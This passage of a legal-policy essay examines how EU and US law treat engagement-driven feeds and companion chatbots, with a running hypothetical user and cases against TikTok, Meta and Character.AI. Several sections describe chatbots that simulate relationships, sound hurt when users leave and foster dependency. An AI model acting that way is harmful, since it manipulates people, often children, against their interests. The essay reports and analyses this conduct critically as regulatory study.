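If a regulator did find a breach, it could fine the company and order it to change or withdraw the feed. The Act lets Ana complain to an authority but gives her no right to compensation, and a redesigned feed would not restore her old interests.

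The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks these models pose, along with cyber attacks and loss of control. Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, makers of the most advanced models commit to assess and reduce this risk. The code describes it as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers, and mentions influence through repeated exchanges. This description is broader than the ban in that it includes beliefs and doesn't depend on finding an individual victim. But it doesn't mention preferences, and the code would apply to the model behind Ana's chatbot but not to the software that ranks her clips.

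### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems and added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It did not change the bans on manipulation and exploitation (text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

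The Commission had concluded that those two bans don't cover sexual deepfakes, because such images don't manipulate the victim into doing anything. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the spread of "nudification" apps as a reason for acting. Lawmakers were therefore willing to extend the list of banned practices within about two years of adopting the Act, once they saw a specific harm it had missed.

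A company can break the new bans without intending to generate such images, if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Unlike the ban on manipulation, the new bans don't require a regulator to find an impaired decision or prove significant harm in each case.

A similar rule for preferences would avoid many of the problems in Ana's case. A regulator would ask whether a feed predictably shifts what its users want, and whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent it. But while an official can recognize an illegal image by looking at it, establishing that a feed reliably changes preferences would require a long trial. Lawmakers would first have to decide which changes a company should prevent.

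## EU action against addictive design

The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI protects people from harmful decisions, but Ana drifted away from her friends without ever deciding to. Other EU rules cover the design of the services themselves. Under the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, the European Commission can make the largest platforms look for risks in their own designs and reduce them. Two further acts are not yet law. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would require companies to let adults switch off features that encourage compulsive use. The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would add stricter rules for services that children use.

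Both proposals use the term "addictive design". According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the term had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

### A duty to look for risks

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from the design and use of their services. These include risks to fundamental rights, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to reduce these risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing an interface or a recommender system.

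If Ana's platform were that large, it would have to assess how autoplay affects its users' sleep and act on any harm it found. The Commission could fine the company for doing either poorly, without having to identify a user whom autoplay had harmed or show how that user would have lived without it.

Requiring companies to investigate their own risks suits slow changes in what people want, because the companies already hold the data. A company that measured only minutes watched would struggle to show that it had assessed its risks properly.

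Although the Digital Services Act imposes a duty to assess risks, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project that follows the Act, points out that the Act does not directly address harmful design aimed at engagement. One recital mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions, but no article specifies what a platform must do about endless scrolling.

The list of risks also leaves out changes in users' tastes and values. If the company behind Ana's feed found that its users were starting to care more about money and less about their neighbours, it could plausibly conclude that it had no duty to act unless the change also damaged their well-being or threatened their rights.

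### The cases against TikTok and Meta

On 6 February 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's design breached the Act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a personalised recommender system (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The Commission thought that these features could lead to compulsive or prolonged use, and that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk.

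The Commission's reasoning is mainly about self-control. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a feed that keeps "rewarding" people with new content could put them into "autopilot mode". The Commission suggested that TikTok change its app's design or face a fine of up to 6 percent of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, 6 percent of which is about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

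The Commission made a similar case against Meta over Facebook and Instagram in July 2026. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* links both investigations to infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, and describes them as still open on 9 November.

A further finding against TikTok, announced on 6 November, is closer to what happened to Ana. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects to the recommender's "rabbit hole effect". The more people interact with one type of video, the more of that type they get. If someone repeatedly watches clips about weight loss, the software treats this as interest and recommends more, according to the Commission press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). TikTok may keep recommending them even after the user presses "not interested" on such a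 clip, as Loupia (2026) reports in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*.

Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, quotes an official who said the investigation was "addressing a business model" built on engagement. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. They also said TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but had not analysed them properly. One practical benefit of Article 34 is therefore that regulators can use a company's own risk assessments as evidence.

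Ana's feed worked the same way, starting with one idle pause on a trading clip. However, the Commission's objection depends on the subject of the videos as well as the repetition. The Commission is worried about endless videos on sadness, isolation or body image, especially for children and vulnerable adults. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) cites research by Amnesty International, which found that TikTok's feed drew children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Nobody has produced comparable evidence about trading clips and contented adults.

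The remedy might still help someone like Ana. If TikTok had to limit how often its feed repeats any one subject, that would slow a drift towards trading without any official deciding that trading is bad. If it only had to limit videos about a few dangerous subjects, its feed could still change what people care about in every other part of life. A working "not interested" button would help in both cases, because it would let people redirect a change while it was happening, as Ammann's account of legitimate change requires.

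All of these findings are preliminary. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) counts three against TikTok in 2026, including one in July on the protection of minors. The companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued a final decision in any of these cases.

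An earlier case did end in a binding decision. In 2024, TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that gave people points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings over its possible addictive effects, and within four months TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU. But TikTok could drop the scheme without giving up its main product, the personalised feed. Dittmer argues that real reform needs binding design rules instead of quick fixes.

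### When watching another clip counts as a decision

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which protects consumers' "transactional decisions". The directive defines these as decisions about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right. This definition fits a shop better than a free feed, where a user can watch clips for three hours without buying anything.

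Courts and officials have broadened the idea. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision directly related to a purchase, such as whether to enter a shop, also counts. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive added the decision to keep using a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. Article 3(3) of the draft would write that reading into law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes it as a clarification of the existing rules.

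If continued use is a decision, a regulator can object to a feature that takes up people's time even if it never costs them money. It could also measure the effect. Suppose the company behind Ana's feed switches autoplay off for a random group of users and finds that they watch for 30 minutes a day, while everyone else watches for 40. The extra ten minutes a day would add up to about 122 hours over two years. The difference between the groups would be good evidence that autoplay keeps people watching when they would otherwise have stopped, but a regulator would still have to show that it did so unfairly.

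The method works much less well once people's preferences have changed. Suppose the company runs the test twice on users like Ana, switching autoplay off for just one week each time.

| Time of the test | Minutes a day with autoplay | Minutes a day without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Twenty-fourth month | 90 | 88 | 2 |

By the end, autoplay hardly matters, because these users look for the next clip themselves. By the second test, the company is distorting their decisions less than before, even though they watch more than twice as much. The test compares what people do with what they would otherwise have done, given what they want at the time, so it misses any change in what they want. Comparing these users with a group that had never had autoplay might show the whole effect, but the company would have had to set up that group two years earlier.

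### What the draft would ban

Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but that rule applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface.

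The word "likely" could let a regulator look at an interface's probable effect instead of the designer's purpose, which helps in Ana's case because nobody meant to manipulate her. The scope of "interface" is less clear. It plainly includes autoplay, but it may not include the formula that chose Ana's trading clips, although the formula probably did more to change her.

An annex would also ban ten tricks in all circumstances. They include confusing double negatives, repeated pressure to reverse a choice, and notifications that falsely suggest that someone has contacted the user, according to Punto Informatico's summary of press reports on a leaked draft. Most of the ten concern purchases and subscriptions. The false notifications are the most relevant to Ana, since an alert that seemed to come from an old friend could easily bring her back to the app. The Commission could add to the list without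 returning to the legislature.

The draft also changes the test for who counts as vulnerable. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age or credulity, while the new text would include any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Many of Ana's late evenings would probably not meet that threshold, but it might cover the listener with a broken heart, whom the AI Act seems to leave out. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, is more critical, and stresses that tiredness, loneliness or money worries can change how people respond to commercial pressure.

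### An off switch for adults

Article 17 recognises autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi). A streak counts the days in a row someone has used an app, so missing a day feels like a loss.

Companies would have to let people turn off addictive features, but would not have to remove them. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), this duty covers features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably be foreseen to do so. A company that did not intend this effect would therefore still have to provide an off switch if it should have foreseen it. This is close to the negligence standard that Graff proposes for online influence.

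The duty would also be fairly easy to enforce. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, breaking any of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice. An inspector would only have to show that a feature falls under Article 17 and lacks the switch, without proving that it changed anyone's decisions.

The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover for infringements widespread across the EU. For other cross-border cases, member states would have to let national authorities impose a maximum fine of at least 4 percent of turnover in the countries concerned. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. Even with unusually quick agreement, Ana would not get a new switch before the end of 2027.

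### Chatbots that act like friends

The draft also treats some chatbots as potentially addictive. According to Punto Informatico, it has specific provisions for chatbots, particularly those that simulate personal relationships. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the leaked text, describes the covered systems as using simulated relationships to prolong interaction. This would probably include a chatbot that sounds hurt whenever Ana tries to leave, but not one that wishes her good luck before a job interview.

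Some experimental evidence supports treating a chatbot's manner as a design feature. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to warmer versions of a chatbot became more attached while enjoying the conversations less. The trial also suggests a weakness in relying on an off switch, because the people who most need one may have become the least willing to use it.

The KIDS Act would go further for children. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 would cover AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Their makers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", assess risks before release and, unless they were very small companies, monitor them afterwards. Social networks and games could not activate these chatbots automatically or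 display them prominently. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

This rule comes closer than anything in the Digital Fairness Act to regulating what people want. A child who depends on a chatbot has acquired a lasting need for its company, which the maker would have to avoid creating. The rule also suits changes that happen slowly. In Roeingh's example, a companion remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says that it missed her, and encourages her to come back when she feels misunderstood. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the chatbot instead of on people.

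The same example shows why the rule would be hard to apply. A teenager who finds comfort in a chatbot may be attached to it without being dependent, and a design may affect a 10-year-old differently from a 17-year-old. Makers would have to predict before release at what point attachment becomes dependency, though the harm may appear only after months of use.

The proposal would by default bar chatbots from using what a child told them in earlier conversations, because memory makes the relationship feel continuous. It makes an exception for safety, since a chatbot without memory might miss that a child had talked about suicide the night before.

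Verfassungsblog's *Specifying a Fourth Integrity* (2026) argues that consumer law, which relies on consent, works for adults because they already have the faculties needed to give it, but that a child cannot meaningfully consent to a design that shapes those faculties before she has fully developed them.

That is a good reason for giving children more protection, but Ana's case raises doubts about the claim that consent works for adults. Throughout those two years she could weigh evidence and refuse an offer, but better notices or easier cancellation would not address standards that the feed may have helped form. The argument about children therefore also applies to her, though less strongly, because she started with settled values and had much more opportunity to notice what was happening.

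### Ana's hours and Ana's wants

The new rules could plausibly reduce the time Ana spends on her phone, because she would reach a natural stopping point more often with autoplay and endless scrolling switched off. This could indirectly protect some of what she wants. She lost interest in her friends partly because she stopped seeing them, so an extra free hour each evening might have preserved those friendships without any official judging which life was better for her.

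However, the time people spend watching is only loosely linked to changes in what they want. Ana could watch cat videos for an hour a day and keep all her values, or watch videos of rich strangers for twenty minutes and come to envy them. A company could comply by shortening its feed while making each clip more absorbing. Switching off autoplay also leaves the ranking unchanged, so Ana would see fewer trading clips, but they might still be all she sees.

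Article 38 of the Digital Services Act already deals with part of this by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender system that does not rely on profiling users. If Ana's platform were large enough, she could have chosen that version in her first week. The experiment on X suggests that choosing it after two years might have changed less, because she would still have followed the same trading accounts.

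Neither law requires a company to repair, or even report, the change in what Ana values. Under the draft, a regulator could fine the company for failing to provide a switch, whether Ana had taken up trading or astronomy. This neutrality is an advantage for anyone who fears officials judging people's tastes. But a company could follow every rule about addictive features and still run a feed that predictably makes its users care more about status.

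### Is there such a thing as addictive design?

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) bases its case for action partly on changes in the market since the 2005 directive, which predates the attention economy. It says that unfair practices now affect consumers on a large scale, putting their economic interests and their mental and physical well-being at risk. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission's impact assessment estimates the whole package could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or roughly €30 for each person in the EU. The figure includes the value of lost time, which is unusual because this field mostly measures financial harm.

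The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, rejects the category of addictive design. ITIF (2026) says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows the features in question cause addiction. It accuses the Commission of confusing addiction with attention and engagement. It argues that if a feature is addictive whenever it leads to "compulsive" or "excessive" use, then absorbing books and television might be addictive too. It predicts uncertainty for businesses and arbitrary enforcement.

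A strong objection to the word "addictive" is that this medical term makes the evidence sound firmer than it is. A teenager who watches videos until midnight may have a problem without having an illness. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder but has no equivalent diagnosis for social media.

The lack of a clinical diagnosis is a weaker objection to the rule. Governments don't usually wait for a diagnosis before regulating a product, and a duty to provide an off switch is mild, so it needs less evidence than a ban. There is also some evidence short of clinical proof. The Meta trials of 2020 showed that ranking affects how long people stay. In Hunt Allcott's experiment, people chose binding limits, which suggests that many use their phones more than they want to, though it doesn't show which features are responsible.

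One possible answer to ITIF's question about what counts as excessive use is any use beyond what people intend. This standard would distinguish a reader who happily finishes a novel at two in the morning from a user who meant to stop at eleven. A company could measure this by asking people in advance how long they plan to stay. But the standard would not help Ana for long, because by the end of the two years she intends to watch for 90 minutes and does so.

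A different objection, from industry, is that the law already covers these harms. Apple, Google and TikTok all argued this in the public consultation, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Some scholars agree about the law but draw the opposite conclusion. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that the 2005 directive should already be read as prohibiting interfaces that use people's data and behavioural weaknesses to keep them engaged. If that is right, many common features have been illegal for years. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but points out that it spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments.

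### Who has to press the switch?

EDRi objects that Article 17 leaves too much to users. The Commission considered requiring companies to switch off attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that people may enjoy a service without wanting a company to keep testing how to hold them there longer than they intended. She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred features that people have to switch on themselves. That group already wanted new rules, though, so their preference is weak evidence of what the wider public wants.

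She compares the off switch to cookie banners. EU law gave people control over tracking, companies turned that control into irritating pop-ups, and the irritation became an argument for weaker privacy rules. The draft has some protection against a repeat. Sibony and colleagues note that Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A switch hidden seven menus deep could be illegal. But even a switch that is easy to find won't help people who never think to use it.

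The choice of default matters especially for slow change, because a setting that protects users from the first day takes effect before their tastes have changed. Suppose one user in ten ever changes the setting. The rule then protects 10 percent of users if the features start switched on and 90 percent if they start switched off. Those who do change the setting will often be people who already regret their evenings online, while people like Ana, who come to like how the feed has changed them, leave it alone.

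A law that switched the features off by default would have a drawback too, because it would override some preferences that may be perfectly sound. Many people like autoplay when they are cooking or listening to music. But they could turn it back on in a few seconds, which is a smaller burden than noticing a gradual change in oneself and working out which setting caused it.

Domínguez de Olazábal also wants lawmakers to clarify how Article 17 relates to the general bans. A feature might be manipulative under Article 10 even though people can turn it off, and she worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence. Ana's company would certainly try this, and could show that the setting had been on her account page for two years and that she had never changed it.

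## US lawsuits over social media and companion chatbots

In most of the important US cases so far, the plaintiffs say that a product has already injured them. They sue under tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, which also covers car crashes and faulty ladders. They can win without a new statute, but they must show an injury that courts recognise and persuade a jury that the company's conduct caused it.

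### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

Kaley G.M., known in court papers as K.G.M., was 20 when her case against Meta and Google's YouTube went to trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. She testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, according to The Washington Times (2026). She blamed recommendations, autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications for her compulsive use of the apps, which she said had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

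Her main claims were negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) and failure to warn. Neither required her to prove that anyone meant to harm her.

The jury answered yes to every question about negligence and failure to warn, with ten of the twelve jurors on her side, Good Morning America reported. It awarded her $3 million in compensation. It also found that the companies had acted with malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, according to the Daily Journal. Meta must pay 70 percent of the total and Google the rest. The vote on the amounts was nine to three, the narrowest majority that California accepts in a civil case.

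One juror said "we wanted them to feel it", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta's share is $4.2 million, roughly eleven minutes of revenue for a company that took in about $200 billion in 2025. The thousands of similar pending claims are a larger threat to Meta. K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate what the other claims are worth.

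MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Both companies appealed in July, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026), so a higher court may still reverse it.

### General and specific causation

Lawyers distinguish general causation, which is whether a product can cause a certain kind of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it caused that harm in a particular person. Studies of thousands of smokers can show that cigarettes cause lung cancer, but they can't show that smoking caused one man's tumour, because some people who never smoked get lung cancer too.

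In K.G.M.'s trial, expert witnesses disagreed over whether social media can be addictive, while the dispute about K.G.M. herself concerned her childhood. Meta said she had faced serious difficulties before she used social media. After the verdict, it added that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That may well be true, but California law doesn't require a single cause. The company's negligence only has to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning it contributed more than trivially, so a jury can accept that a girl had a hard time at home and still find that an app made things worse.

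Ten jurors thought it more likely than not that both companies had done so. Their finding is much weaker evidence about social media in general than a good experiment, because they were judging one person's life with the help of experts the two sides had hired. Later plaintiffs can use the same experts on general causation, but each has to prove specific causation from her own history.

Gradual change makes that second step much harder. Suppose that out of 1,000 women like Ana, 200 would come to care more about status than friendship within two years without the feed, and that 260 do so with it. The relative risk (RR) is 260 divided by 200, or 1.3. If nothing else distinguishes the women, the chance that the feed made the difference for any one of the 260 is

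(RR − 1) / RR = 0.3 / 1.3 = 23 percent

A civil plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, so she would lose on these figures alone. She would need a relative risk above 2, which here would mean that more than 400 women changed. Some US courts have used this threshold. In a 1995 case about Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, a federal appeals court wanted evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

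If a million women used this feed, it would have changed 60,000 of them, but no woman could show from the statistics that it had probably changed her. Every individual claim would therefore fail, even though general causation would be certain.

The formula counts only the net increase, so it can understate a plaintiff's chances. If the feed also turned some women away from status, it must have turned more than 60 of the 260 toward it. Evidence about the individual can also help, as K.G.M. could point to diagnoses and to the ages at which she began using each app. An adult whose interests drifted has no diagnosis, no obvious starting date and usually no record of what she cared about before. Other events during the two years, such as a new job or a friend moving away, could also have caused the change.

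Time limits add another difficulty. California generally gives an injured adult two years to sue, and that period often starts when she has reason to suspect the injury. Someone who changes a little every day, and likes the result, may never have reason to suspect an injury.

### Blaming the design instead of the content

Until recently, many of these cases would have ended before reaching a jury. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If Ana sued over a misleading trading clip, the company could reply that a user had made it.

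Plaintiffs sue over the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents blamed their sons' deaths in a crash on a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. A federal appeals court let the case continue because Snap could have made its product safer without editing or removing anyone's posts. The same reasoning fits autoplay quite well, since a company can turn it off without removing any videos.

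It fits recommendations less well. Judges in the two large groups of social media cases disagreed about this in 2023. In the California state cases, which include K.G.M.'s, Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the negligence claims go ahead. In the federal cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed complaints about weak parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete, but held that Section 230 barred complaints about endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive use. The K.G.M. verdict treated recommendation systems and autoplay as product decisions. The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial* (2026) points out that this runs counter to the protection Section 230 has traditionally given. That conflict makes the verdict's treatment of these features an obvious target for the appeal.

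Separating design from content also complicates the argument about causation. A plaintiff has to persuade the jury that the design harmed her, but the design works only because of what is in the videos. Autoplay, for example, wouldn't keep a child up until midnight if the videos bored her.

The First Amendment's protection of speech sets another limit. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The majority left open whether this covers a feed that responds solely to how users behave. Ana's feed is close to this, because nobody at the company decided that trading clips deserved a wider audience.

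Section 230 protects a company only for what others say, so a company that calls its recommendations its own speech may lose that protection. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a dangerous challenge, a federal appeals court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression and so outside Section 230. Companies reply that a newspaper's letters page is both other people's writing and the editor's work, and that the law can protect both.

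These limits are a problem for lawsuits over slow preference change. Plaintiffs can most easily challenge autoplay and notifications, but the ranking probably did more to change Ana, and it has the best claim to protection as speech.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A chatbot's replies raise a different problem, because no other user wrote them. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had close business ties to the company. She alleged that the app was defective and negligently designed, and that the company failed to warn of its dangers and engaged in deceptive trade practices.

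Garcia said her son had become withdrawn, spent more and more time alone in his room and left his school basketball team. So her account of the harm included a change in what he cared about, much like Ana's drift away from her friends. But her legal claim depended on his death. If he had only lost interest in basketball and preferred the chatbot's company, she would have had very little to sue over.

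The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the conversations, partly because users have a right to receive speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output is speech, but she accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights. She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

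At the motion to dismiss stage, before either side had presented evidence, Conway declined to decide whether chatbots have free speech rights, though the ruling is often described as deciding that they have none. The distinction between a defect and an idea is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a video app, because the alleged defect can be something the chatbot says, such as a character telling a lonely boy that it loves him.

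In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms. No jury considered whether the chatbot had caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, adults grew more attached to warm chatbots. That finding would give a future plaintiff some support on general causation, though the experiment did not study suicide or children.

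### Meta's settlement with the states

State attorneys general can sue without proving that a company harmed any particular child. In 2023, a group of them accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by minors, misleading the public about the risks, and illegally collecting young children's data. They relied heavily on Meta's internal research, according to EPIC, a US privacy group. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and eight days later the two sides announced a settlement, which still needed court approval.

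The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta says it will pay about $12.7 billion, plus another $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. The Free Speech Center reports that Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the deal too weak, and that New Mexico had already won its own case. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that personal-injury and school-district claims remain open.

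For users under 18, Meta would have to

- limit use to two hours a day and block it between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits
- hide the number of likes and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- offer a feed that isn't personalised
- give an independent auditor wide access to information, and let the auditor report concerns to the states.

Hiding like counts and appointing an auditor have more to do with what teenagers want than the time limits do, though the time limits will probably attract the most attention. A girl who sees like counts every day learns what her friends admire. Hiding the counts could weaken one influence on how much she cares about status, without anyone deciding how much she ought to care. The auditor could matter even more if the job included checking for changes in what teenagers care about. But the states were concerned about mental health,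 and an auditor who looks only at compliance may never measure those changes.

Settlements also have a legal advantage over statutes, because a company can agree to terms that a state might be unable to impose. In 2025, a federal appeals court blocked the part of an earlier California law that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because that part restricted one kind of content. Meta has now agreed to much the same restriction in a settlement.

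### California's new statutes

In 2025, California passed SB 243, a law regulating companion chatbots. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Enacts Landmark Age Verification, Social Media Warning, and AI Chatbot Safety*, and annual reporting to the state begins in July 2027. Companies must disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human, and they must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

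An early draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques for encouraging more use. Legislators removed that part, although it came closest to dealing with gradual attachment. The remaining duties do very little for an adult who knows she is talking to software until she is in crisis.

In September 2026, California enacted AB 1709, which bars social media companies from offering "addictive" features, including infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, to anyone under 16 (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). Another law in the same package sets penalties of up to $1 million per child for large platforms that negligently harm children (ABC News, 2026, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*). The EU's draft rule would let adults switch such features off, while AB 1709 removes them altogether for under-16s.

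AB 1709 covers recommendations, so it would have stopped the process that changed Ana if she had been 15. It also takes away recommendations like those that helped Ellie House understand herself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that such a broad definition would in effect ban social media for under-16s and cut them off from "essential information and experiences", according to DanvilleSanRamon. Meta objects that it uses personalisation to keep teenagers' content suitable for their age.

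Meta, Google and TikTok sued in November to block the law before it takes effect in January 2027. Meta accuses California of making itself the "editor, curator, and controller of online speech", as quoted by Lecher. The companies also argue that Section 230 bars the law, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. If they win on either ground, states would have to rely on narrower rules about features such as notifications.

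The effect of banning recommendations would also depend on the platform. *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the 'Social Reckoning'* (Mackiewicz 2026) describes a computer model of how misinformation spreads. In the model, replacing a popularity-based algorithm with a chronological feed made a modest difference to the quality of what people saw on Facebook and Twitter, almost none on Reddit, and a very large one on TikTok, where any video can reach any user. The model covers information, not tastes, but Ana's feed of strangers' clips is much more like TikTok than Reddit.

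Congress is considering a national law. The Senate's version would require platforms to take care that their designs don't harm minors, but Mackiewicz notes that it ties this duty to clinically diagnosable symptoms. The House version has no such duty. Neither version would cover a healthy teenager who comes to care about different things.

### Would Ana have a case?

Suppose Ana lives in California, has lost $400 trading, and then changes her mind and decides to sue. She is an adult, so AB 1709 and the Meta settlement don't help her. She would have to rely on general law.

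A negligence claim would probably fail for lack of a recognized injury. Courts compensate for physical injury, property damage and, in some circumstances, serious emotional distress, and Ana has suffered none of these. Negligence law usually excludes purely financial losses like her $400. She could argue that she lost two years with her friends, but she enjoyed those two years. No established tort treats a change in someone's values as an injury.

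American law once compensated people for something similar. Under the tort of alienation of affections, a husband or wife could sue an outsider who had destroyed their spouse's love. California abolished the tort in 1939, but a few states, including North Carolina, still allow it. Only the abandoned spouse can sue. The law has never treated the spouse whose feelings changed as a victim, and it doesn't cover friends.

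Consumer law offers slightly more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decisions. The company behind Ana's feed never promised not to change her tastes. But if it gave her a "not interested" button and kept showing her trading clips after she pressed it, the button could be deceptive. The FTC could prove that by testing the software, without examining Ana's mind. A claim about the ranking would be harder, unless the company had made a specific false statement about how it worked.

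The FTC's power over unfair practices doesn't depend on a false statement, but it does require a substantial injury. Under the 1980 policy statement, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, so the FTC could add up the trading losses of millions of users, though that total would not include lost friendships. The company would answer that users could have avoided the losses by not watching. The FTC could reply that people can't avoid an influence they can't notice. That argument is reasonable, but it is untested for changes in taste.

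The FTC can also demand information from companies before it accuses them of anything. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they profit from engagement. It could also ask companies that run social media feeds whether they have measured changes in what users care about. This may be its most useful power for addressing harmful changes of this kind, because the companies are best placed to detect them.

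Ana can't enforce the FTC's rules herself. California's unfair competition law lets individuals sue if they have lost money or property, so her $400 loss might be enough for her to sue. But she could generally recover only money the defendant took from her, and hers went to other traders and a broker. She might win an order to stop an unfair practice, but not compensation for how she has changed.

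### Old principles or new statutes?

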